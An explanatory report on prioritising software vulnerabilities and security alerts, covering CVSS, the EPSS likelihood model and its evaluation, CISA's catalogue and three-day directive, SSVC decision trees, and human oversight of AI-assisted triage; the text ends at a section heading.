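# AI in ranking security risks and detecting emerging threats, and the place of human judgement

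## What it means to prioritise security risk with AI

Security risk prioritisation means deciding which dangers to deal with first when there are too many to deal with at once. In computer security, this mostly involves ranking vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could use) and alerts (automatic notices that activity on a network may be hostile). Companies have long sorted both with fixed rules and numerical scores. They now also use machine learning, which estimates danger from patterns in past attacks, and language models, which can read logs and reports and draft an assessment. Governments apply similar methods to threats outside computing, where findings that come wholly or partly from such systems are called AI-enriched intelligence.

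Organisations need to rank security flaws because they don't have time to fix them all. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 open flaws in its software. Attackers will use 100 of them within the next 30 days, but nobody knows which 100. Staff can fix 500 flaws in that time. If they chose at random, they would on average fix 5 of the dangerous flaws and leave 95 open. With perfect foresight, they would fix all 100 and have time for 400 other repairs. A ranking system is useful to the extent that it raises the number of dangerous flaws fixed from 5 towards 100.

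Sorting by severity does not shorten the list enough for the staff to handle. The usual severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10, and many organisations treat 7.0 and above as urgent. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, that rule means acting on more than half of all published vulnerabilities. If the organisation's own list resembled the published one, the staff would have over 5,000 urgent flaws and time for a tenth of them. Empirical Security helps build a competing score, so it has an interest in the comparison.

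The organisation also cannot simply fix more flaws. Somebody has to test and install each repair, and a repair can itself cause an outage. The analyst Ben Emons says in International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) that "Every patch is a chance for something to break". Repair rates are poor even for flaws known to be dangerous. Tenable (2026), a security vendor, cites a Verizon report which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

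The example's base rate, the proportion of truly dangerous items before any sorting, is 100 in 10,000. This 1% is a round number and probably high for a single month. Published estimates differ by a factor of six. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck puts the exploited share of vulnerabilities at about 1.4%, a figure that has stayed stable. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) gives about 0.3%, based on attacks confirmed by the US cyber security agency CISA. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Each body counts the attacks it can observe or confirm, so the lower figures partly reflect narrower coverage. None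 of the three estimates covers a 30-day window, and all describe published flaws in general rather than one organisation's backlog.

### Three different tasks

Ranking the 10,000 flaws is the most orderly of three tasks that people call prioritisation, because the flaws form a known list. Publicly listed flaws have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. A flaw stays on the organisation's list until somebody fixes it, and a month after the ranking, staff can check how many of the flaws they passed over were used in attacks.

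In alert triage, a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, has to pursue or close each alert soon after it arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes a scenario in which a platform compares data from user accounts, devices, networks and cloud services, then shows analysts the most pressing incidents first. Over time the organisation grows confident that the platform suppresses false alarms correctly, and the outcome is good. But if the platform had suppressed a real attack, the analysts would have had no particular reason to look for it and would have been just as confident.

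Detecting problems that nobody has listed is even harder, because there is nothing to sort. Software can learn what normal activity looks like on a network and flag departures from it. It can also look for combinations of weaknesses. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an AI model links a harmless-looking configuration error, some excessive access permissions and a minor software flaw into a route an intruder could use to gain control and move through the network. Ranked by severity, each of the three would be near the bottom.

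An organisation can roughly count, after the fact, what its ranking missed among 10,000 known flaws, and it can re-examine a sample of closed alerts. It has no comparable way to count the unlisted problems its software failed to notice, because nothing records them until the damage shows. Good results on a list of known flaws are therefore weak evidence of how well the same product would spot something new.

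### From a score to a decision

Risk in this field combines likelihood (how probable an attack is) with impact (how much harm it would do). The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose a flaw in a company's billing system has a 2% chance of attack in the coming month, and a successful attack would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000. A flaw on a test machine has a 50% chance of attack, but losing the machine would cost only $20,000, so the expected loss is $10,000. The billing system therefore ranks higher by risk, even though the test machine is much more likely to be attacked.

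Many of the scores in daily use measure only severity or only likelihood, although risk depends on both. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, complains that most security teams still rank flaws by CVSS, which measures how bad an attack could be in theory. Those teams would fix a flaw scored 9.8 that nobody is attacking before one scored 7.2 that attackers are already using. Cisco Talos recommends adding the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw within 30 days. This is a sensible addition, but the group's own comparison labels the EPSS score "risk" when it measures only likelihood. A team that took the label literally would fix a test machine first if its flaw was the most likely to be attacked, even if an attack there would do little harm.

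A risk score is also several steps away from a decision. Suppose a model scores one of the 10,000 flaws at a 4% likelihood of attack, which ranks it 612th. The software may then recommend, for example, leaving the flaw until the next quarterly update. A decision is made only when somebody with the authority to do so commits staff to the repair or accepts the risk of waiting.

In practice the last step often doesn't happen. The staff work down the list and stop at 500, so nobody opens entry 612 or checks whether it is on the billing system. Nobody decided to ignore it, but for most of the list, the ranking and the shortage of staff time have the same effect as that decision. If entry 612 is one of the 100, it is a false negative, a real threat that the system ranked low, and it may go unexamined until someone investigates the break-in.

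The same thing has happened publicly to the catalogue on which many other rankings depend. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database and used to aim to analyse every CVE, adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised entries that meet certain criteria. It marks the rest "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It also moved its older backlog, about 29,000 entries by NDTV's account, into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST warns that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and invites users to request analysis by email, but this helps only if somebody has already noticed the flaw. Security products that use NIST's lists to work out which customers a flaw affects will probably have less information about these entries, so a low place in NIST's ranking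 can lead to a low place in others.

People can instead take the decision in advance by writing a rule. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive that makes US civilian agencies ask four questions about each flaw. MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies* gives them as follows:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
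- Would the attack give full control of the system?
- Is there evidence that attackers already use the flaw?

If at least three of the answers are yes, the agency has three days to act (Federal News Network, *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities*, 2026). Within that time it must fix the product, disable it or take it off the internet (Satter, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026). When CISA tried the rule on one large agency's records, only 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

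Applied to the 10,000 flaws, those proportions would mean about 100 urgent repairs and over 6,000 postponed ones. The match with the example's 100 is a coincidence, because CISA's 1% are the flaws that meet its conditions, and attackers may not choose the same ones. But the rule has an advantage over a list that ends wherever the staff run out of hours, because identifiable officials chose the threshold and can defend it or change it. Agencies may not be able to keep to it, however. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's section for known exploited vulnerabilities, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Federal News Network that he doubts more than a hundred agencies can manage three days at present.

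### What people need in order to stay in charge

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants AI to support human judgement in security work without replacing it. Its guidance relies on four ideas that are easy to confuse, but can be distinguished using an example in which an AI system flags a company's payroll server as possibly controlled by an intruder and recommends disconnecting it from the network.

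A *human in the loop* is a person who must decide before the system's output takes effect. In this case, the server stays connected until the analyst on duty approves disconnecting it. The Australian guidance calls for such approval where an action has a high impact or changes a system's state. It would allow software to act alone only within a narrow scope that people have approved beforehand, and only where they can undo the result. *Explainability* is the ability to say which inputs and steps produced the output, in terms the user can check. Here the analyst can see that the recommendation rests on a 3 a.m. login from a country where the company has no staff, and can phone the employee whose account was used.

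*Traceability* is the ability to follow an output back to the evidence, data and model version behind it. With it, an investigator can retrieve the login record six months later and see which version of the model was running that night. *Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The head of security operations has to answer to the board if the alarm was false and 2,000 people went unpaid, or if the alarm was real and the analyst ignored it.

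A company can easily have human oversight, explainability or accountability without the other two. An analyst who approves 300 recommendations in a shift is in the loop but may be unable to explain any of them. Complete logs offer little reassurance if no one is accountable for the decisions they record.

### Why the pressure grew in 2026

Prioritisation matters more because the lists of vulnerabilities are long. When Empirical Security announced its new model in mid-2026, there were more than 318,000 published vulnerabilities to score, and the total has risen considerably since. NIST reports that submissions to the catalogue grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by Help Net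 Security. VulnCheck's count for the year reached 100,222 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) records that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were well above the forecasts from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, which predicted 59,427 for the year in February and raised this to about 66,000 in June, according to Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*.

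AI explains much of the rise, though nobody can say exactly how much. Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes a jump in new reports that coincided with the AI company Anthropic's announcement on 7 April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find flaws on its own. By 22 May Anthropic claimed the model had helped to identify more than ten thousand serious bugs. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the year's rise to AI-assisted searching. But VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 published CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total by Cornelißen's account.

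Some of that gap comes from record-keeping. Anthropic's total included bugs that were not yet public, CVE entries have no standard field for AI involvement, and cloud providers often repair their own services without requesting a CVE number. Changes in reporting habits also raise the count without any increase in discoveries. Epoch AI gives the example of Linux, whose developers began assigning their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and then issued thousands for bug fixes. Using data up to April 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) still put AI-discovered flaws below 1% of the total, and traced some of the growth to organisations entering older advisories into the catalogue. The rise itself is not in dispute, but the credited counts are best read as a minimum and Bressers's "majority" as an informed estimate.

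Attacks have also increased, though more slowly than disclosures. Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. These counts may still rise, since evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. Suppose the organisation's list doubles to 20,000 flaws, attackers will still use 1% of them, and staff can still fix 500. Choosing which flaws to fix at random would still catch 5 of the dangerous ones, but would leave 195 open instead of 95. A perfect ranking would still catch all 200, so the quality of the ranking matters more as the list grows.

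Organisations also have less time to rank their security risks. VulnCheck's median interval between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic. Some flaws are exploited much sooner. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure. An organisation that updated its ranking once a month could easily have been attacked through that flaw before learning of it.

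## How a model scores the likelihood that a software flaw will be attacked

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published vulnerability a score, which is strictly the probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. Empirical Security generates the scores, and FIRST publishes them free every day. Outsiders can download the archive and compare old scores with what happened later.

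The first version, whose scores were published from 2021, could run in a spreadsheet. It used 16 facts about a flaw to estimate the chance of attack in the year after the flaw was published. Practitioners found a year too long for planning repairs, so version 2 (2022) shortened the period to 30 days. It also switched to machine learning. Version 3 followed in March 2023, version 4 in March 2025 and version 5 on 15 June 2026. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3 in detail, and the later versions appear to keep its basic design while adding data.

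### From data to a daily probability

Version 3 used 1,477 inputs, or features. About three-quarters of them only recorded which vendor's product had the flaw. Others covered the type of weakness, phrases in the description such as "remote attacker", the components of the severity score, the flaw's age and its number of mentions on Twitter. A few recorded whether anyone had published attack code and whether security-testing tools could scan for the flaw. Version 5 added a measure of how popular the attack code is on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The EPSS developers adapted it from a measure devised in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026), which uses signs of interest such as stars and copies.

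Training the model also requires labels, which are the right answers for past cases. These come from organisations that run sensors, such as the security company Fortinet and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation. The sensors include intrusion-detection systems on working networks and honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers. For each flaw, the developers record a 1 for every day on which any sensor detected an attempt to exploit it and a 0 for every other day. An attempt counts even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors detected attempts against 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws. The estimates of 0.23% to 1.4% in the previous section are much lower, probably in part because they are based on stricter evidence.

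EPSS learns from these examples with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts flaws with a series of questions, such as whether attack code is public and whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and gives each resulting group an estimate. The first tree is crude. The software builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, then a third to correct the errors that remain, and so on for 65 rounds in version 3. Each tree adds to or subtracts from a running total, and a formula converts the total into a probability:

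probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose a flaw starts with a total of −4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Trees that test for attack code add 1.5 and trees that test for network access add 0.8, which brings the total to −1.7, or a probability of about 15%. Because later tests in a tree depend on the results of earlier ones, the same fact can raise one flaw's score a lot and barely affect another's.

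Ranking flaws depends only on the order of their scores, but a score used as a probability must also be the right size. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten flaws scored at 10% sees an observed attempt within 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 on data up to 31 October 2022, scored every flaw as of 1 December and compared the scores with the attempts that sensors recorded over the rest of the month. Forecasts and outcomes matched closely. They also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Because attacks are rare, even a forecast that gives every flaw the same low score can come close to 0. Sensors recorded attempts against about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% score would have produced a Brier score of about 0.04.

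After training, software automatically gathers the latest inputs each day and recalculates every score. Sensor reports train the model but do not feed into the daily scores, and FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Some contributors sell this information, and a score that jumped after each sighting would reveal it. The developers also tried including recent attacks and found that the model relied on them too heavily, giving low scores to any flaw without a recorded attack. Because the daily scores leave out sensor reports, a flaw that attackers are using today may have a modest score. FIRST tells users that evidence of an attack should override the score.

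### What "observed" leaves out

A 0 in the training data means that no contributing sensor reported an attempt to attack the flaw. A flaw that was attacked where no sensor could detect it therefore gets the same 0 as a flaw that nobody attacked.

Most of the sensors rely on signatures, which are patterns written to recognise a particular attack. When version 2 was current, CERT/CC (2022), a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, estimated that only about 10% of CVEs had a signature. These sensors could not have registered attacks on the rest. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the sensors mostly monitor internet-facing networks, so they are poorly placed to detect attacks on factory equipment, medical devices or vehicles. One of their examples is a flaw in the keyless entry systems of certain cars. They claim only that their data plausibly represent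 mass exploitation, which excludes careful attacks on a few targets.

Version 4 of EPSS added malware activity and detections on individual computers to its evidence, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. This should help with attacks that never cross a monitored network, but not much with attacks on electronic car keys.

The developers' own tests cannot measure how much the sensors miss, because they rely on the same sensors to identify which flaws attackers used. In the 10,000-flaw example, suppose the sensors would register attacks on only 80 of the 100 flaws that attackers use. The staff fix 500 flaws, including 56 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20. A test based on the sensors would show that the staff had fixed 70% of the attacked flaws, when the true figure is 60%.

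A score of 5% means a 5% chance that at least one contributing sensor, anywhere, registers an attempt. The chance of an attack on a particular organisation's server could be far lower, or higher if the organisation has enemies whose attacks the sensors rarely detect. CERT/CC guessed that the sensors at the time were mostly in ordinary mid-sized offices in North America. It advised organisations to check the scores against their own records before relying on them.

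### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Three figures describe how well a ranking has worked:

- Coverage = attacked flaws selected ÷ all attacked flaws
- Efficiency = attacked flaws selected ÷ all flaws selected
- Effort = all flaws selected ÷ all flaws on the list

Suppose the staff use a score to choose their 500 repairs, which fix 60 of the 100 attacked flaws. Coverage is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. Efficiency is 60 ÷ 500, or 12%. Effort is 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%. The staff have repaired 440 flaws that nobody attacked and left 40 attacked flaws open.

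An efficiency of 12% sounds poor, but with 500 repairs and only 100 attacked flaws, nobody could do better than 20%.

| How the staff choose 500 flaws | Attacked flaws fixed | Attacked flaws missed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 95 | 5% | 1% |
| With the score | 60 | 40 | 60% | 12% |
| With perfect foresight | 100 | 0 | 100% | 20% |

Raising efficiency usually lowers coverage, and vice versa. If the staff fixed only the top 100 flaws, and these included 30 of the attacked ones, efficiency would rise to 30% and coverage would fall to 30%. Whether that is better depends on the costs of a repair and a break-in. EPSS includes neither figure, so someone in the organisation has to choose the cut-off.

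According to its developers' data, prioritising flaws by EPSS rather than by severity covers the same share of attacked flaws with far fewer fixes. Jacobs and colleagues found that fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or above would have covered 82% of the flaws attacked in December 2022, but would have required fixing 58% of all published flaws. With version 3 of EPSS, the same coverage required fixing 7.3%. Empirical Security reports a similar reduction for version 4, from 50.7% to 6% of published flaws at about 75% coverage.

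### The developer's test of version 5

Coverage and efficiency depend on the cut-off, so the developers compare whole rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the usual statistical name for efficiency, and recall is the name for coverage. The developers plot efficiency against coverage at each cut-off from the top of the list to the bottom, then measure the area under the line. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, because its efficiency at any cut-off is about the share of attacked flaws in the whole list.

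Empirical Security reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data from 4 May 2026, an improvement of 23%. Random guessing would score about 0.025. The announcement describes the measure without naming it, but the description and the random score both fit the area under the precision-recall curve. If that is the measure, about 2.5% of the 318,000 published flaws, or roughly 8,000, counted as attacked.

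The comparison is fair in that both versions ranked the same flaws on the same day. But the company measured its own product and sells support for it. FIRST does not release the underlying data, the model or the code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The announcement also doesn't give the share of attacked flaws each version would identify for a given amount of work, so a team that can fix 500 flaws can't tell how many more attacked flaws it would fix by using version 5.

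Scores from different dates can't be used to judge which version of the model is better. Version 3 scored 0.779 in December 2022, well above version 5 in 2026, but the sensors, the list of flaws and the share of them under attack had all changed in between.

### An outside test

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested EPSS in November 2026 against the public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA has kept since November 2021. CISA adds a flaw when it has credible evidence that attackers have used it, and US civilian agencies must then deal with it by a set date. The catalogue is short: Akhoundali and colleagues counted 1,513 entries in February 2026. In December 2022 it contained only 5.9% of the flaws the EPSS sensors detected under attack that month.

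The researchers used archived files to reconstruct the scores that two groups of newly published flaws had 30 days after publication, which kept later knowledge out of the rankings. They selected the top 5% of each group, once by EPSS and once by CVSS, and counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to the catalogue in the following 180 days. They left out flaws already in the catalogue on day 30.

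| Flaws published | Flaws ranked | Selected (5%) | Later added to the catalogue | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

A random 5% would have caught about 2 of the 40 in 2025, so EPSS did roughly eight times better than chance. It still missed 24, and the CVSS selection also missed 21 of those.

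Ties complicate the CVSS results, because the scale has only one decimal place and thousands of flaws share a score. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 that scored exactly 9.8. The researchers gave those places to the flaws published earliest, and CVSS caught 5. Other ways of breaking the tie could have produced anything from 3 to 9. Even 9 is well short of the 16 that EPSS caught, so its lead in 2025 does not depend on the tie-break. In early 2026 the possible range for CVSS was 1 to 5 and EPSS caught 3, so either score could have come out ahead. EPSS scores are much finer, so few flaws tied, and no way of breaking those ties would have changed its totals.

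The small counts limit the conclusion even without the ties. The early 2026 group has only 11 flaws, so each one changes coverage by 9 percentage points, and the two scores differ by a single flaw. The flaws that only one score caught are more informative. In 2025, EPSS alone caught 14 and CVSS alone caught 3. If the two scores were equally good and the 17 flaws were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 times. In early 2026, EPSS alone caught 1 and CVSS alone caught 2, which is as even as a split of three can be. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no such test because the flaws may not be independent. For example, CISA might add several after one campaign of attacks, and the 17 flaws would then provide less information than 17 independent ones.

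The study's main test also leaves out the fastest attacks. In the 2025 group, 92 flaws were already in the catalogue by day 30, more than twice as many as the 40 in the main test. When the researchers repeated the test at day 7, EPSS caught 23 of 60 flaws and CVSS caught 14, although breaking ties differently could have raised the CVSS figure to 21. Every EPSS score in the study came from version 4, so the study does not test the claims for version 5. It also counted catalogue entries within 180 days, whereas EPSS predicts sensor alerts within 30, so EPSS may have been right about some highly ranked flaws that CISA never listed.

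The 2025 result is decent independent support for using version 4 rather than CVSS alone when a team can examine only 5% of new flaws. The early 2026 result is too small to count for or against doing so.

### Low scores for flaws known to be under attack

Critics often point to flaws that had low EPSS scores when CISA added them to the catalogue. Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, cites Parla's finding that scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter the catalogue, and says that Gordeychik's analysis of a longer period confirms the pattern. Version 3 of EPSS used the catalogue as an input, so a high score measured after CISA lists a flaw may just reflect the listing.

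In some cases, EPSS gave a useful warning. The flaw CVE-2025-68613 scored 3.5% a week after its publication in December 2025 and 63.8% by day 30. CISA listed it about seven weeks later, on 11 March 2026. A team that checked the score only in the first week would have missed the rise.

The developers replied to the criticism in *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?*, published by Cyentia, the research firm that used to host EPSS. They explain that the KEV catalogue records past attacks, whereas EPSS estimates the likelihood of attacks in the coming month. Just under 100 catalogue entries had appeared in the sensor data at some point but not in September 2023. They add that low-scoring flaws are more likely to require local access to a machine or existing privileges, or to have no published attack code.

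The first reply works for old entries, but not for a flaw that CISA has just added on fresh evidence. The second attributes the low scores to a kind of attack that EPSS tends to rank low. That tendency is a warning for teams worried about intruders already inside their networks.

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, however, some low-scoring flaws will be attacked. In the 10,000-flaw example, the staff leave 9,500 flaws open and attackers use 40 of them, or 0.42%. A model that gave each of those 9,500 flaws a score of 0.42% would have been right on average. A repeated pattern of low scores for attacked flaws is therefore better evidence of a fault in the model than a single case. CERT/CC described such a pattern in 2022, when it said EPSS fairly consistently gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be using in internet-connected devices.

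A member of the EPSS group at FIRST wrote CERT/CC's critique, but even he had no access to the data or code, which only a handful of people could see. FIRST replies that several commercial partners shared their data on condition of confidentiality. It calls transparency a goal but puts accuracy first. The critic also objected to the phrase "exploited in the wild", arguing that the model actually forecasts alerts on the contributors' networks. In its reply, FIRST now writes of "observing" attempts, but its *What is EPSS?* still says that the score estimates whether a flaw "will be exploited in the wild".

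EPSS depends less on a few data suppliers than it did. CERT/CC knew of two sources of attack data in 2022, and Cyentia later named seven. CERT/CC never rejected EPSS outright. Its later guide, *EPSS → SSVC Intro*, says the score can be a valuable input to CERT/CC's own decision-tree method.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that attackers could also adapt to the ranking, either by choosing low-scoring flaws because defenders leave those open, or by planting misleading material on GitHub and Twitter to change the scores. In 2023 the developers knew of no evidence of either. The possibility of planted material is worth reconsidering because Version 5 gives GitHub activity a larger role, and anyone with an account can add a star.

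### When the model changes and the flaws do not

A model trained on past attacks goes out of date as attackers change their habits. Empirical Security says version 3 lost a little accuracy over its two years of use, so the developers have good reason to replace old versions. But a new version can change a flaw's score overnight even though nothing about the flaw has changed.

This happened on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 took over. The vulnerability-tracking site cvelogic's histories of the published scores for *CVE-2026-5613*, *CVE-2026-5213*, *CVE-2026-5913* and *CVE-2026-5839* all show a jump on that date.

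| Flaw | Score before 15 June | Score on 15 June | Approximate increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5613 | 0.09% | 0.69% | 8 times |
| CVE-2026-5213 | 0.04% | 0.71% | 18 times |
| CVE-2026-5913 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 3 times |
| CVE-2026-5839 | 0.03% | 0.20% | 7 times |

The change of model is by far the most likely explanation for four scores jumping on the same day. The four flaws are not a random sample, so they don't show that scores rose in general, and all four scores stayed below 1%. But a team that reviews every flaw scoring above 0.5% would have found two of them on its list that morning, and could easily have concluded that attackers had become interested in them.

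Rules of this kind are common. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) offers a script that labels flaws low, medium, high or critical, with fixed boundaries at scores of 10%, 50% and 90%. The script would have labelled all of these flaws low before and after the change, but a flaw near a boundary could have switched label. Mertens, a specialist who writes about EPSS, also described version 3 as the current model in April 2026, more than a year after version 4 had replaced it. A busy security team can also miss a change of version.

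Teams can use the percentile that FIRST publishes beside each score, which gives the share of flaws that score the same or lower. A rule to review the top 5% keeps the workload steady when all the scores rise together, but the flaws on the list can still change because a new version also changes their order. FIRST's archived files record which version produced each score, so a team that stores the version with the score can tell when a jump coincides with a change of model. *EPSS Models* describes a paid service from Empirical Security that offers older versions, so customers can compare the old and new scores before they adjust their cut-offs.

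## What a risk ranking leaves undecided

Because risk depends on harm as well as likelihood, even a perfectly accurate likelihood score would not settle which flaws to fix. The usual rule is to act when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of acting:

probability of a successful attack × loss if it happens > cost of the repair

Suppose each repair costs £40,000, including testing and downtime. Flaw A has a 2% chance of causing a £5 million loss, and flaw B has a 60% chance of causing a £50,000 loss.

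| Flaw | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | £5,000,000 | £100,000 | £40,000 | Fix |
| B | 60% | £50,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | Leave |

A ranking by likelihood would put B far above A. A repair becomes worthwhile when the probability of the loss reaches the cost of the repair divided by the size of the loss, which is 0.8% for A and 80% for B, so no single likelihood cut-off can give the right answer for both.

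The result depends on the size of the loss and the chance of a successful attack on this company, and EPSS estimates neither. If the loss from flaw A were below £2 million, the company should leave it unfixed.

Whether a repair is worth its cost also depends on the period considered. If flaw B has a 60% chance of attack every 30 days, its chance over 60 days is 84%, because 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The expected loss rises to £42,000, and the repair becomes worth its cost. Somebody has to choose whether to compare the cost of a repair with the risk over one month or over a longer period.

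Few organisations have a reliable loss figure for each of 10,000 flaws, so most use a severity score or a short set of questions instead.

### What a CVSS score measures

CVSS scores describe how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much technical damage an attack could do. In version 3, the most widely used, an analyst answers eight questions. Four concern the difficulty of the attack: whether it works over a network, needs special conditions, requires an account with certain privileges, or depends on a user doing something first. Three concern whether attackers can read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or make the system unusable (availability). The last, called scope, is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary.

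Each answer has a fixed weight. For a flaw whose damage stays within that boundary, the formulas are:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Suppose an attack works over a network and needs no special conditions, account or user action. The weights for these four properties are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so exploitability is about 3.9. If the attacker can cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each has a weight of 0.56, so impact is about 5.9 and the flaw scores 9.8. If a user has to click a link first, the user-interaction weight falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. Thousands of flaws can tie at 9.8 because there are few possible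 combinations of answers.

These formulas don't take into account who owns the software or what they use it for. CVSS does have optional "environmental" metrics, which let an organisation adjust a score for the importance of the affected system, but the National Vulnerability Database does not supply them by default because they differ between organisations (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). A team that relies on published scores will therefore give a flaw rated 9.8 the same score on a payment server as on a spare laptop.

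Even the basic questions require judgement. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/27/2026* (2026) includes two sets of ratings for the flaw CVE-2025-31957. In the set submitted with the flaw, attack complexity is high and the loss of confidentiality is low. NIST's analysts rated the complexity as low and the loss of confidentiality as high, because they found no stated factors that would limit either. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which ratings differed between people, and even for the same person at different times.

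### One flaw, three organisations

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2019, produces a recommended action instead of a number. An analyst answers a series of questions, and each combination of answers leads to an outcome. CISA's version has four possible outcomes:

- **Track:** fix the flaw in the normal update cycle.
- **Track\*:** fix it in the normal cycle but watch it more closely.
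- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve supervisors and senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible.

Suppose attackers are already using a flaw in office software. The flaw gives them full control of a computer, but only after somebody opens a malicious file.

| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is there attack code or evidence of attacks? | Active | Public data, such as CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws |
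| Automatable: can an attacker automate the early steps of an attack? | No | The flaw's description and the vendor's notes |
| Technical impact: how much control does an attacker gain? | Total | The flaw's description and the vendor's notes |
| Mission and well-being: how much would an attack harm essential work or people? | Low, medium or high | The organisation |

The outcome now depends entirely on the last answer. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) describes three fictional organisations that would answer differently. A small-town leisure centre would answer "low", which leads to Track. A supermarket chain would answer "medium", which leads to Attend, and a country's only electricity generator would answer "high", which leads to Act. In practice the answer should also depend on the machine, since the electricity company could reasonably answer "low" for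 a computer that only displays the canteen menu.

The mission answer also greatly affects how real flaws are rated. Koscinski and colleagues had an experienced security team apply SSVC to 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were in CISA's catalogue. With the mission answer set to "high", all 13 were rated Act. With "medium", eight were rated Act and five Attend, and with "low", eight were rated Attend and five Track. In the 384 flaws that Al Haddad and colleagues studied, changing only the mission answer from "low" to "high" cut the share rated Track from 96.1% to 48.2%.

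CISA publishes its own answers to the exploitation, automation and technical-impact questions in a dataset called Vulnrichment, which covered 45,621 flaws by November 2024. CISA leaves the mission question blank. Its June 2026 directive uses much the same three questions but replaces the mission question with one about whether the system is exposed to the public. Public exposure is much easier to check, but it doesn't measure how badly an agency needs the system.

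SSVC also doesn't consider how disruptive a repair would be. Two flaws with the same answers to its questions get the same recommendation, even if one repair takes ten minutes and the other shuts a factory for a day.

### Why scoring systems disagree

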